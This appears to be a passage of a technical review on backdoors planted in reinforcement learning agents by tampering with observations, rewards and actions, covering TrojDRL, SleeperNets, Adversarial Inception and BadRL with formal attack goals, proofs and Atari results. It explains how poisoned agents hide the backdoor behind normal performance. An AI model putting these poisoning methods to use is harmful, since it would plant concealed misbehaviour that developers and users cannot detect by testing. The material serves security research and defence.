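# Backdoors Planted in Reinforcement Learning Agents by Tampering with Their Observations, and Why Normal Performance Does Not Reveal Them

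## How an agent learns from observations, and what an interceptor can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving rewards for the results. Developers use it to play video games, steer robots and fine-tune language models. A backdoor in such an agent is a behaviour, usually acquired in training, that appears only when the agent observes a chosen signal, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the agent performs its task about as well as an agent with no backdoor.

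Most published attacks plant the backdoor by interfering with training. For example, an attacker known as a man in the middle can intercept messages between the agent and its environment and alter some of them in either direction. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) described what they believed to be the first backdoors planted during the training of deep reinforcement learning agents, which use a neural network to choose their actions. Later work has moved on to simulators, shared datasets and physical robots.

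### The learning loop

Suppose a company wants a robot to carry parcels around an office building, and first trains it in a simulator. At each time step, the simulator sends the robot's control program an observation, which consists of a camera image and a set of distance readings. The program picks an action (forward, left, right or stop). The simulator calculates where the robot ends up, then sends back a reward and the next observation. The reward is +1 for a delivered parcel, −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. An episode runs from one pick-up until the robot delivers, crashes or runs out of time. As the robot gathers experience, the training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

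Researchers model this as a Markov decision process, a tuple $M=(S,A,R,T,\gamma)$. $S$ is the set of possible states of the robot and the building, and $A$ is the set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that move. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got into the corridor. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

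A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a delivery fifty steps away adds about 0.61 to the return and a delivery a hundred steps away adds about 0.37, so the robot gets a higher return by taking the shorter route. Some papers, including *TrojDRL*, state the attacker's aims with an undiscounted sum.

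The value function $V_\pi^M(s)$ is the return an agent can expect on average if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ in the process $M$. Its companion $Q_\pi^M(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$V_\pi^M(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\gamma V_\pi^M(s')\,\right]$$

where $r$ is the next reward and $s'$ the next state. Value spreads backwards through this equation. If the lift lobby turns out to be a good place to be, the corridor leading to it gains value too. A false reward spreads in the same way, so tampering at one step can change what the agent learns about the steps before it.

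Deep Q-networks (DQN) learn an estimate of $Q$ and pick the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjust the policy directly, using the advantage $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average choice in that state. With either method, an attacker who wants the robot to turn right when it sees a trigger generally has to make turning right look like the better choice there.

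The description so far assumes that the agent sees the state itself, and most of the papers use the letter $s$ both for the true state and for what the agent receives. Tampering makes the two differ. If somebody adds a small mark to the camera image, the simulated robot and the walls stay where they were, and the simulator still bases the reward on what really happens. The agent then learns from a record that pairs false images with true rewards. A mark that hides nothing and appears at random gives the robot no reason to drive into a wall, because a collision reduces the reward by the same amount with or without the mark. Altering observations alone is therefore a weak way to plant a backdoor, and the published attacks generally also alter rewards or actions, or use inside knowledge of the network.

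### Deception, degradation and backdoors

Several kinds of attack on agents involve false observations, and evidence about one can easily be mistaken for evidence about another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies them separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

Evasion means deceiving an agent that has finished training. For example, an attacker alters a robot's live camera feed so that the robot misjudges what is in front of it. The robot's network stays the same, and the robot works normally again once the attacker leaves. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker intercepts the sensor data of some agents in a team before their policies act on it, and the attack counts as effective if the team's safety cost rises. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich,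 Chen and Li (2019) studied an attacker who could only eavesdrop on the actions and rewards passing between agent and environment. Even so, the attacker could train stand-in models on related tasks and use them to find inputs that misled the real agent.

Availability poisoning degrades an agent's learning. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017), an attacker tried to teach a DQN agent to lose at Pong by changing the game's pixels, but not the score, while the agent was learning to play. The agent's reward soon fell below that of an untouched agent, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment. A developer watching the reward would know that something was wrong. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar damage from tampering with stored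 data. The attack disturbs rare decision patterns until the dataset no longer contains them, and the agent's general performance drops.

An attacker usually plants a backdoor during training and exploits it later. NIST notes that backdoor poisoning is the only class of attack in the literature that needs control of both the training data and the data the finished system receives, since someone has to show the agent its trigger. For a robot, the second kind of control can be as simple as placing an object in front of the camera.

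In one experiment in *Execute Order 66* (Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022), the attacker tied the misbehaviour to a single game state picked in advance, with no added signal. In NIST's terms, this is targeted poisoning. In another experiment, the attacker tied the misbehaviour to a mark that could appear over any state, which makes it a backdoor.

### The attacker's two aims

Kiourti and colleagues put the attacker's goal into formulas that later papers have largely kept. Write $J(\pi,E)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $E$, $\pi^*$ for a normally trained policy, $\tilde\pi$ for the poisoned one, and $\tilde E$ for the same environment with the trigger present. The attacker wants a benign return close to that of a normal agent,

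$$\left|J(\pi^*,E)-J(\tilde\pi,E)\right|<\epsilon_1,$$

and as large a loss as possible under the trigger,

$$\max\;\left(J(\pi^*,E)-J(\tilde\pi,\tilde E)\right).$$

The definition also requires that the trigger hardly affect a normal agent, so that $\left|J(\pi^*,E)-J(\pi^*,\tilde E)\right|<\epsilon_2$. Without this condition, ordinary fragility would count as a backdoor. For example, if every delivery robot swerves at a bright mark on the floor, the swerve does not indicate tampering.

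Under the first formula, the attacker succeeds only if the poisoned agent does not do visibly worse on ordinary deliveries, so a good score on those deliveries cannot show whether an agent is clean or successfully poisoned.

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) scores the changed behaviour by how likely the agent is to take a target action $a^+$ when it sees the trigger, instead of by the damage done. A trigger function $\delta$ adds the trigger to a state $s$, giving $\delta(s)$. The poisoned policy $\pi^+$ should make $\pi^+(a^+\mid\delta(s))$ as high as possible, averaged over states and whatever the consequences. The paper restates the other aim, which it calls attack stealth, as a small average gap $|V_{\pi^+}^M(s)-V_\pi^M(s)|$ between the values of the poisoned and normal policies in the untampered process.

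Attack success rate measures the attacker's control over the agent, and the fall in return measures the harm. A high figure for one does not imply a high figure for the other. For example, a delivery robot may stop every time it observes the trigger. Stopping in an empty corridor may lose it only a few seconds, but stopping between closing lift doors could wreck it.

The definition of "stealth" is also narrow, since it covers only how well the trained agent performs. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) point out in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that earlier attacks could meet this definition and still leave rewards in the training data that the environment could never have produced. A simple check for rewards outside the environment's range would detect them.

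The two aims conflict when the attacker chooses the poisoning rate, written $\beta$ in the papers, which is the share of training time steps in which the attacker inserts the trigger. If the rate is too low, the agent may not learn the backdoor. Raising it makes the backdoor easier to learn but leaves less clean experience for learning the real task, so ordinary performance may suffer. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors through shared datasets and saw ordinary performance fall as they raised the share of altered data.

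### Levels of access

A threat model states what the attacker can see, change and know, and an attacker may have one of these powers without the others. The eavesdropper described by Inkawhich and colleagues could see actions and rewards but not change them. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for rewards, between read and write access. The malicious simulator it studies has neither kind of access, because many robotics simulators return only the next state and leave the user to compute the reward. NIST classifies attackers separately by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how it works, and a grey-box attacker falls in between.

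| Access | What it means for the delivery robot | Published example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | The attacker alters the camera image on its way to the control program | Behzadan and Munir | Degraded learning, no backdoor |
| Observations and rewards | The attacker also alters the reward that comes back | Kiourti and colleagues, weaker attacker | Backdoor |
| Observations and executed actions | The attacker alters the image and has the simulator carry out a different movement from the one the program chose | Rathbun and colleagues, *Beware Untrusted Simulators* | Backdoor, with rewards neither read nor changed |
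| Stored training data | The attacker rewrites logged images, actions or rewards before the robot learns from them | Gong and colleagues; Rathbun and colleagues, *Adversarial Inception* | Backdoor |
| Knowledge of the network's parameters | The attacker reads the network's weights and uses them to choose small changes to the image | Foley and colleagues | Backdoor, with rewards and actions left alone |

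An attacker can tamper at more than one level. Kiourti and colleagues also studied a stronger attacker, a company the client hires to train the agent, which can change observations, actions and rewards together. Their weaker attacker represents a tampered training environment, and the client can watch the training as it runs.

An attacker who knows the agent's network weights can do more by altering observations alone. Foley and colleagues made only tiny changes to the images and did not tamper with the reward or policy. This was possible because they calculated each change from the network's current weights, so that an ordinary learning step also moved the agent towards the misbehaviour. When they calculated the changes on a different network and tried them on an agent playing the game Breakout, the attack failed for every action they tried to induce, even with all of the training data altered.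 An interceptor who reaches only the camera cable cannot read the agent's weights, and so would also have to calculate the changes on a different network.

A paper's stated threat model can also understate the access its method uses. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, trained a wheeled robot whose observation combines a camera image with laser distance readings. In their threat model, the attacker can alter only the image, not the reward function or the other sensors. Yet their procedure adds a second training objective that pushes the policy towards the target action on altered images, and it uses the learner's advantage estimates to choose when to tamper. An attacker who controlled only the image feed could do neither. The experiment is therefore good evidence about an attacker who can change the training code, but much weaker evidence about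 an interceptor.

Specialists classify the same attack differently. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) sort published backdoors by whether the attacker breaks in through the training run, a software component, or the packaging of a finished model. They mark *SleeperNets* as needing knowledge of the environment's transition function. Rathbun and colleagues, in their own comparison, mark it as needing access to observations and rewards but not that knowledge. One of the two attacks that Vyas and colleagues introduce edits the weights of an already trained model, so it requires no interception.

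### Tampering during an episode and after it

The attacks of Kiourti and colleagues happen during an episode. At each step, the attacker decides whether to insert the trigger before the observation reaches the agent, and can change the reward after the agent acts. *SleeperNets* calls this the inner loop and proposes attacking in the outer loop instead, after the agent has completed an episode undisturbed. The attacker then reads the whole record of the episode, chooses which steps to alter, and passes the altered record to the learning algorithm.

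An attacker who waits until an episode ends can see from the record whether a given step led to a delivery or a crash, which nobody knows while the episode is running. The timing matters most when the attacker changes actions. If an attacker forces the delivery robot to turn right into a shelf during the episode, the robot crashes and the penalty goes into the training data. In *Adversarial Inception*, Rathbun and colleagues instead change the action in the record after the episode has ended, so the robot never performs the altered action. The log can show a right turn at a moment when the robot drove forward and went on to deliver its parcel.

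Editing completed episodes may require more access than altering each step as it happens, depending on where the attacker starts. *SleeperNets* assumes the attacker has already broken into the machine on which the agent trains, so both kinds of tampering need the same access. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues argue that a simulator has to act on each step as it comes, and that editing completed episodes often requires malware that can reach the working memory of the victim's machine. The same limit applies to an interceptor on the sensor channel, who handles each message once and cannot call it back.

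The effect of an alteration also depends on the learning algorithm. DQN stores past experience in a replay buffer and reuses it, so an altered record can keep influencing training for some time. Policy-gradient methods usually discard old experience as the policy changes. Foley and colleagues note that an attacker on these methods has to keep producing new alterations to match the current policy.

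In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset that somebody else collected, so there is no live channel to intercept during training. The attacker only has to publish or maintain the dataset. Gong and colleagues altered 10% of the data for three robot-control tasks and one driving task, without access to the environments or to anyone's training run. They then trained agents on the data with nine offline algorithms, and all nine were vulnerable. Performance without the trigger fell by 3.4% on average. When the trigger was present for about 5% of the time steps, performance fell by between 47.4% and 64.7%, depending on the task. *CS-GBA* (2026) also tampers with the dataset and uses Gong and colleagues' attack, BAFFLE, as its baseline. These results are strong evidence that trusting shared data is risky, but they don't directly apply to an interceptor on a live sensor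 feed, who has no finished dataset to edit.

The term "man in the middle" is used for attacks at several of these levels, including two that do not plant a backdoor. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses it for an attacker who changes the learner's actions and rewards during training, but not its observations, to force a complete policy on the agent in every state, without a trigger. In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026), the attacker first listens, then feeds false sensor readings to an agent that has already learned its task while steering the real system somewhere dangerous.

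A result that holds for one kind of interceptor can fail for another with only slightly less access. Rangi and colleagues proved this for a setting in which the attacker interferes only when the learner departs from the policy the attacker wants. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which the attacker cannot force that policy by changing only rewards, and tasks in which it cannot do so by changing only actions. An attacker who can change both succeeds against any learning algorithm that meets their definition of efficient, and the number of changes needed grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of episodes.

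## What the proofs say about combining a backdoor with normal performance

The attacker wants the agent to perform normally and to obey the trigger. Training experience has to be split between these aims, but the finished policy need not sacrifice one for the other, because it can follow one rule for ordinary observations and another for triggered ones.

### Why one policy can meet both aims

A policy assigns a choice of action to every observation the agent could receive, including observations that never turn up. The delivery robot's policy is like a very long table with one row for each possible camera image. If the trigger is a mark that appears nowhere in the office building, the robot never looks up the rows for images with the mark during ordinary deliveries. Someone could change all those rows to "turn right", and the robot would deliver as many parcels as before.

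To state this formally, let $S$ be the set of ordinary states and $S_\delta$ the set of their triggered versions $\delta(s)$. The argument needs the two sets to be disjoint, meaning that they have no member in common. Take an optimal policy $\pi^*$ for the ordinary process $M$ and define a new policy:

$$\pi^+(\cdot\mid x)=\begin{cases}\pi^*(\cdot\mid x) & \text{if } x\in S\\ \text{the target action } a^+ \text{ with probability 1} & \text{if } x\in S_\delta\end{cases}$$

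In the untampered process, the agent visits only states in $S$, so $V_{\pi^+}^M(s)=V_{\pi^*}^M(s)$ for every ordinary state. The loss of ordinary performance is zero, and the attack success rate is 100%. The construction works for any target action, however harmful.

The contents of the triggered rows would not affect a tester's scores on ordinary deliveries, no matter how many the tester ran. But the argument shows only that such policies exist. It gives no reason to think an attacker can get a learning agent to acquire one.

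*Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) summarises some earlier attacks that relied on a similar split. In those attacks, the policy matches a normal one on a "safe subspace" of states that the agent can visit without tampering. On an "unsafe subspace", which a normal agent never reaches, the policy serves the attacker. The trigger alters observations to move the agent from the safe subspace to the unsafe one.

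The attack that Wei and colleagues study themselves has no such split, and there the two aims do compete. Their attacker releases a finished policy and later makes small changes to how the system responds to actions, for example by slightly desynchronising a motor. The altered system can reach only states that the normal system could also reach. The policy depends on nothing but the current state, so it must behave the same way in that state whether or not the attack is under way. They therefore define stealth with a margin $\varepsilon$:

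$$V^M_{\pi^+}\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,V^M_{\pi^*}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the released policy must keep at least 95% of the best achievable value. A larger margin lets the attacker do more harm, so a strict performance test limits the attack in this setting, though even a test with no margin would not limit it in the disjoint case.

Whether real triggers are disjoint from ordinary observations depends on the trigger and the place. If the robot's trigger is a yellow floor mark and the loading bay already has one, the robot has a single row for both, and turning right at the loading bay makes it miss deliveries. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues assume disjointness for their proofs but expect attacks to work without it if triggered observations are rare enough in the original task.

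### Getting an agent to learn such a policy

A training algorithm searches for a policy with a high return in whatever process it experiences. By tampering, the attacker replaces the ordinary process $M$ with an altered one, $M'$. Rathbun and colleagues therefore treat the attack as choosing an $M'$ so that a policy $\pi^+$ trained in it has a high average $\pi^+(a^+\mid\delta(s))$, for attack success, and a small average gap $|V_{\pi^+}^{M}(s)-V_{\pi}^{M}(s)|$, for stealth. Both values in the gap are measured in the real task $M$, so a poisoned agent does not count as stealthy just because it collects a lot of false reward in $M'$.

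In the altered process, the trigger appears at each step with probability $\beta$, and the building responds to the robot's movements as usual. The attacker must still choose the rewards. The simplest approach, which Kiourti and colleagues used with $c=1$, is to give a reward of $+c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other action whenever the trigger is present. Rathbun and colleagues use two small counterexamples, one for each aim, to prove that no choice of $c$ and $\beta$ makes this work in every task.

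In the counterexample for attack success, the agent sees the trigger in its starting state. The target action pays $c$ and nothing afterwards. The other action costs $c$ at once but leads to a state called "Survive", where the agent can collect $c$ at every later step. Rathbun and colleagues put the value of the other action at $c/(1-\gamma)-c$, which is greater than $c$ whenever the discount factor is above one half. At $\gamma=0.9$ that makes $9c$ against $c$, so the best policy ignores the trigger. A larger $c$ does not help, since it scales both sides equally. (Their sum leaves the first of the later payments undiscounted. Discounting it as usual gives $8c$ and moves the threshold to two thirds, with the same conclusion.)

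The counterexample for stealth concerns a starting state without the trigger. Two paths lead to a finish worth $c$, and the slow path passes through one more state than the fast one. A normal agent takes the fast path, because discounting makes a later payment worth less. A poisoned agent has learned to collect the bonus $c$ whenever the trigger appears, so each state along the way is worth an extra $\beta c$ on average. The slow path offers one more chance of a bonus and delays the finish by one step, and it becomes the better choice when

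$$\beta+\gamma>1$$

For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a trigger in 5% of steps, the sum is 1.04 and the agent dawdles. The false rewards have damaged its behaviour in a state with no trigger.

These are worst-case results. For any given $c$ and $\beta$, fixed reward changes fail in at least one task, but they can still work well in many others, including some Atari games.

To remove the weakness, Rathbun and colleagues let the altered reward depend on the agent's situation. In a triggered state the learner receives 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, minus the discounted value of whatever comes next. Substituted into the Bellman equation, the subtraction cancels the future:

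$$V_\pi^{M'}(\delta(s))=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbb{1}[a=a^+]-\gamma V_\pi^{M'}(s')+\gamma V_\pi^{M'}(s')\,\right]=\pi(a^+\mid\delta(s))$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[a=a^+]$ is 1 if the agent takes the target action and 0 otherwise. The value of a triggered state is then the probability that the agent takes the target action there. If the robot turns right and hits a shelf, the crash no longer lowers the value of turning right.

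A further adjustment, to the reward on the step that leads into a triggered state, stops this false value from spreading backwards to ordinary states. Every policy then has the same value in $M'$ as in $M$ at every ordinary state. To prove this, let $d$ be the largest difference between the two values. The difference at any state equals $\gamma$ times an average of the differences at the states that follow, so $d$ is at most $\gamma d$. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, $d$ must be zero. Because this holds for every policy, even an agent halfway through training has the same expected discounted return from an ordinary starting state as it would without tampering. The return here is calculated from the rewards the learner receives.

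Two theorems follow:

- A policy is optimal in the triggered states of $M'$ if and only if it takes the target action with probability 1 in all of them.
- A policy is optimal in the ordinary states of $M'$ if and only if it is optimal in $M$.

An agent that learns $M'$ perfectly therefore ends up with a policy of the kind constructed earlier, which performs as well as possible on ordinary deliveries and takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears.

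The theorems rest on strong assumptions. Besides disjointness, they require each triggered observation to come from exactly one ordinary observation, so that the proof can match them up. A mark large enough to hide an obstacle would break this condition, because a blocked corridor and a clear one could look the same. The altered reward also uses the exact value of the agent's current policy in each state, which a real attacker can only estimate. The altered rewards can also grow without limit, which Rathbun and colleagues name as the main weakness of their attack.

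### When rewards must stay in their normal range

Many training programs clip or rescale rewards before the agent learns from them, which can erase a very large false reward. In *Adversarial Inception*, Rathbun and colleagues therefore require every altered reward to lie between the lowest and highest rewards the environment can naturally give. The attacker also cannot change rewards on moves between two ordinary states. They prove that, under these rules, neither fixed nor situation-dependent reward changes can guarantee success.

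Their proof uses a task with one decision. From the starting state, the ordinary action leads to a state called "Prosper", which pays 1 at every step for ever. The target action ends the episode with nothing. Natural rewards lie between 0 and 1. Take a discount factor of 0.9 and suppose that the agent sees the trigger at the start. The ordinary action pays nothing immediately, but what follows is worth

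$$0.9+0.9^2+0.9^3+\dots=\frac{0.9}{1-0.9}=9$$

The attacker can give at most the maximum reward of 1 for the target action, after which the episode ends. Ignoring the trigger is worth 9, so the agent does better to ignore it. To reverse the choice, the attacker would need to give a reward of more than 9, over nine times the largest natural reward. A capped reward at a single step has less influence on an agent that gives more weight to the future. At a discount factor of 0.99, the attacker would need to give more than 99.

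An attacker might instead force the agent to take the target action some of the time during training, as Kiourti and colleagues' stronger attacker could. That changes how often the agent takes the target action but not what the action leads to, so the values stay at 9 and 1.

To get around the limit, Rathbun and colleagues give the attacker access to the recorded actions as well, so that the attacker can credit the target action in the training data with good results that other actions produced.

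| What the attacker changes, with rewards kept between 0 and 1 | Value of the target action | Value of the ordinary action |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and rewards | 1 | 9 |
| Observations and rewards, with the target action sometimes forced | 1 | 9 |
| Observations, rewards and recorded actions | 10 | 9 |

The value of 10 is the ordinary action's true value of 9 plus a bonus of 1. With this extra access, and with disjoint triggered states and a one-to-one trigger as before, Rathbun and colleagues similarly prove that the target action is the best choice in every triggered state, and that a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of $M'$ exactly when it is optimal in $M$. The calculation for triggered states concludes that the target action is at least as good as any other, which by itself would allow ties.

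For policies that are not yet optimal, the guarantee is weaker than in *SleeperNets*, where the altered process gives every policy its true value at ordinary states. Here, the altered process can give an imperfect policy more than its true value, because the false record sometimes replaces a poor outcome with a good one. The altered and true values are certain to agree only once the policy is optimal.

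Limits on rewards therefore hinder only an attacker who can change nothing except observations and rewards. The example is also a worst case, and in some tasks the older attacks still work under the limit. Actions in the game Breakout, for instance, seldom have lasting consequences, so a small false reward can outweigh them. Some attackers also don't need access to rewards. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues prove comparable guarantees for an attacker who changes only observations and what happens after the agent acts.

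### A man in the middle who dictates a whole policy

Rangi and colleagues found a similar boundary for a man-in-the-middle attacker who imposes a whole policy without a trigger. Their theorems show how much such an attacker's power can depend on whether rewards are bounded, though they do not directly concern backdoors.

The proof for bounded rewards uses a task with two states and two decisions per episode. At each decision the agent can stay or move to the other state. Staying gives an average reward of 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, and moving gives a reward of 1 from either state. The attacker wants the agent always to stay, and may interfere only when the agent moves. An agent that starts in state 1 and stays both times receives an average total reward of $0.25+0.25=0.5$.

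Now suppose that the agent moves to state 2 and then stays there. An attacker who controls only rewards can set the reward for the move to 0. But the agent then stays in state 2, as the attacker wants, so the attacker may not change the 0.6 it receives there. The attack fails because moving first is still worth 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the alternative.

Controlling only actions is not enough. The attacker can secretly turn the move into a stay, but the agent then earns $0.25+0.25=0.5$, the same as if it had obeyed, and the attacker needs disobedience to earn strictly less. An attacker who controls both actions and rewards can turn the move into a stay and report a reward of 0 for it. Disobeying at the first decision is then worth 0.25, so always staying becomes the better policy.

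Without a limit on rewards, the attacker no longer needs to control actions, because it can make any departure from the chosen policy look as bad as necessary. Rangi and colleagues prove that this works even for an attacker who starts out knowing neither the rewards nor how the environment behaves. The attacker estimates the rewards during training and makes the false penalties large enough to account for its uncertainty. The extra tampering needed because of this ignorance grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of episodes.

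In both successful cases, the total amount of tampering grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes, because an efficient learner soon settles on the policy that looks best and departs from it only about $\sqrt{T}$ times. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a million episodes would require about a thousand interventions and a hundred million would require about ten thousand, so the share of episodes affected falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. In the bounded case, Rangi and colleagues also show that no attack can succeed against every efficient learner with tampering that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, because an existing robust algorithm withstands it.

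The impossibility results assume that the attacker interferes only when the learner departs from the behavior the attacker wants, so they don't rule out every reward-only attack by someone willing to tamper all the time. An attacker who also added reward for obeying would have to do so in nearly every episode, and the total tampering would grow in proportion to $T$.

Together, the two lines of work suggest that a strict limit on rewards is useful against an interceptor who cannot alter actions. They don't show that it is a sufficient defence, because each impossibility proof gives only particular tasks in which the attack fails, and a developer would need to know that their own task is one of them.

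### From optimal policies to trained networks

In *SleeperNets* and *Adversarial Inception*, Rathbun and colleagues apply theorems about optimal policies to real agents on the grounds that training algorithms aim to maximise return. This step is plausible but unproven. A deep network trained for a limited time may never reach an optimal policy, and the theorems do not show whether such a network has learned the backdoor, the ordinary task, both or neither.

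Most of their experiments use PPO. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mathematics of PPO's convergence is still largely open. The paper proves a convergence theorem, assuming finitely many states and actions and reasonably accurate advantage estimates. For an idealised version of PPO with exact gradients, it shows that training reaches a point where the gradient of the return is small, so small changes to the network there make little difference to the return. Such a point can still be far from the best policy. The bound also contains an error term that does not shrink with longer training unless the step size shrinks too.

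Even when an algorithm does converge, it can take a very long time. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes an earlier result that a standard policy-gradient method, even with exact gradients, can stay close to an inferior policy for a number of steps inversely proportional to the initial probability of the best action. If a robot starts with a one in a thousand chance of turning right when it sees the trigger, it may need many updates before it does so regularly, even if turning right is optimal in the altered process. The same obstacle can keep an agent from learning its ordinary task. It also qualifies the finding that forcing the target action achieves nothing. Forcing doesn't change the values of the actions, but a real agent's progress also depends on which actions it gets to try.

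Real agents also fail to make full use of their experience. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, found that trained policies performed well below the best experience they had generated. An attacker may therefore fill the training data with evidence for the target action and still get an agent that only partly learns from it. On a simulated motorway-merging task, for example, the attack built on the inception theorems produced the target action only 61.6% of the time.

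Rangi and colleagues' results depend on a different assumption, that the learner explores efficiently enough for its losses to grow only as $\sqrt{T}$. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for small problems whose states can be listed in a table. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), those exploration methods do not carry over directly to large or continuous state spaces, where deep reinforcement learning relies on rules of thumb. The $\sqrt{T}$ figure therefore does not predict how much tampering an attacker would need against a robot that learns from camera images.

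Treating a policy as a table is a simplification. Changing one row of a table leaves the others unchanged, but a neural network uses the same weights for every observation, and an image with a small mark in one corner is almost identical to the image without it. Training the network to turn right on marked images can make it more likely to turn right on unmarked ones, and training on unmarked images can weaken its response to the mark. Rathbun and colleagues note in *SleeperNets* that larger reward changes strengthen the attack in principle but may make it harder for a deep network to generalise. Disjointness ensures that some policy can behave differently on marked and unmarked images, but a particular network still has to learn to distinguish them.

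The *SleeperNets* theorems also hold for any poisoning rate below 1, however small, because the best action in a state does not depend on how often the agent visits it. In theory, a trigger that appeared once in a million steps would be enough, but a robot trained for a million steps would see it about once and could hardly learn a reliable response from that.

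## Simulation experiments in which observations and rewards are both altered

In the published experiments, agents typically saw the trigger thousands of times, a tiny fraction of the millions of steps in a training run.

### The first results, on Atari games

Kiourti and colleagues tested their weaker attacker, who can change only observations and rewards, on six Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Q*bert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. The agent sees the screen, chooses from a small set of joystick moves and earns points. Occasionally, the attacker adds a visible patch to the screen and replaces the reward with a fixed +1 or −1.

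The attacker needed to alter as few as 20,000 of the 80 million states in a training run (0.025%). Across the games, the poisoned agents then took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present.

The most detailed figures are for Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks and loses a life when the ball gets past. Kiourti and colleagues switched the patch on at a random moment and left it on until the agent lost a life. The agent poisoned by the weaker attacker lasted 26 states on average, while a normal agent lasted 723. The ball takes about 20 states to return to the paddle, so the poisoned agent typically missed it on the first or second return.

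Without the patch, the poisoned agent lasted 621 states on average and the normal agent 613. This difference is negligible given standard deviations of 463 and 364. The patch did not harm the normal agent, which lasted at least as long with it as without it. In this game, the attack therefore met all three conditions in Kiourti and colleagues' definition.

In Breakout, the stronger attacker, who also controls the agent's actions during training, reduced the 26 states only to 24, so controlling the actions helped very little.

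These figures measure survival rather than points, for which the paper gives only smoothed curves. It also does not report how many agents the researchers trained for each game. In *SleeperNets*, a later paper from another group, Rathbun and colleagues replicated the weaker attack against PPO, a different learning algorithm. They used false rewards of the same size and put the trigger in 0.03% of steps. Attack success averaged 98.5% in Breakout and 88.2% in Q*bert over three agents per game, and the agents kept at least 99% of a normal agent's return.

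### Fewer poisoned steps, but more knowledge

*BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023) cuts the poisoning rate to 0.002% or 0.003%. The attacker tampers only when the target action would lose the agent a lot of reward. The attacker also tunes the trigger so that learning to respond to it changes the network in much the same direction as learning the game, which makes the agent less likely to forget the backdoor between the trigger's rare appearances. In the main version, the attacker overrides the agent's actions as well as changing its observations and rewards.

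Cui and colleagues tested the attack on four Atari games, with five training runs each, and it succeeded 100% of the time in all four. Without the trigger, the agents matched a normal agent in Pong and Breakout, and reached 99% of its performance in Space Invaders and 94% in Q*bert. Choosing when to show the trigger also made the attack more effective after training. In Breakout, showing it in 0.47% of time steps cut the agent's performance by 85%.

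At the same low rates, TrojDRL reached 99% attack success in Pong but only 16% to 35% in the other three games. Kiourti and colleagues had used a rate eight to twelve times as high, so these results are not a failure to replicate theirs.

Cui and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker does not know which learning algorithm the victim uses. But the attacker needs unlimited practice in a simulator of the untampered task to learn which moments matter. Rathbun and colleagues point out that tuning the trigger also requires gradients from the victim's network, which an outsider would not have.

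Cui and colleagues also removed some of these powers in turn and retrained agents on Breakout. Each cell in the table gives attack success first, then performance without the trigger as a share of a normal agent's.

| Version of BadRL | 0.003% of steps | 0.03% of steps | 0.3% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% / 100% | 100% / 97% | 100% / 24% |
| No control over actions | 88% / 99% | 82% / 96% | 100% / 53% |
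| Hand-made trigger, with control over actions | 4% / 98% | 93% / 84% | 100% / 0.2% |

At the lowest rate, the attacker lost 12 percentage points without control over actions and 96 without the tuned trigger. The attack therefore works at such a low rate mainly because of the tuned trigger, which requires access to the network. No version in the table lacks both powers, the case most relevant to an attacker who can reach only the sensor and reward messages.

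In the right-hand column, at 0.3%, the attacker tampered too much. Every version reliably produced the target action, but the agents lost between about half and nearly all of their ability to play, which any developer who looked at the scores would have noticed.

### Tasks beyond Atari

The SleeperNets attack alters randomly chosen steps in each finished episode. The theory calls for exact state values, but the attacker estimates them from the rewards that followed.

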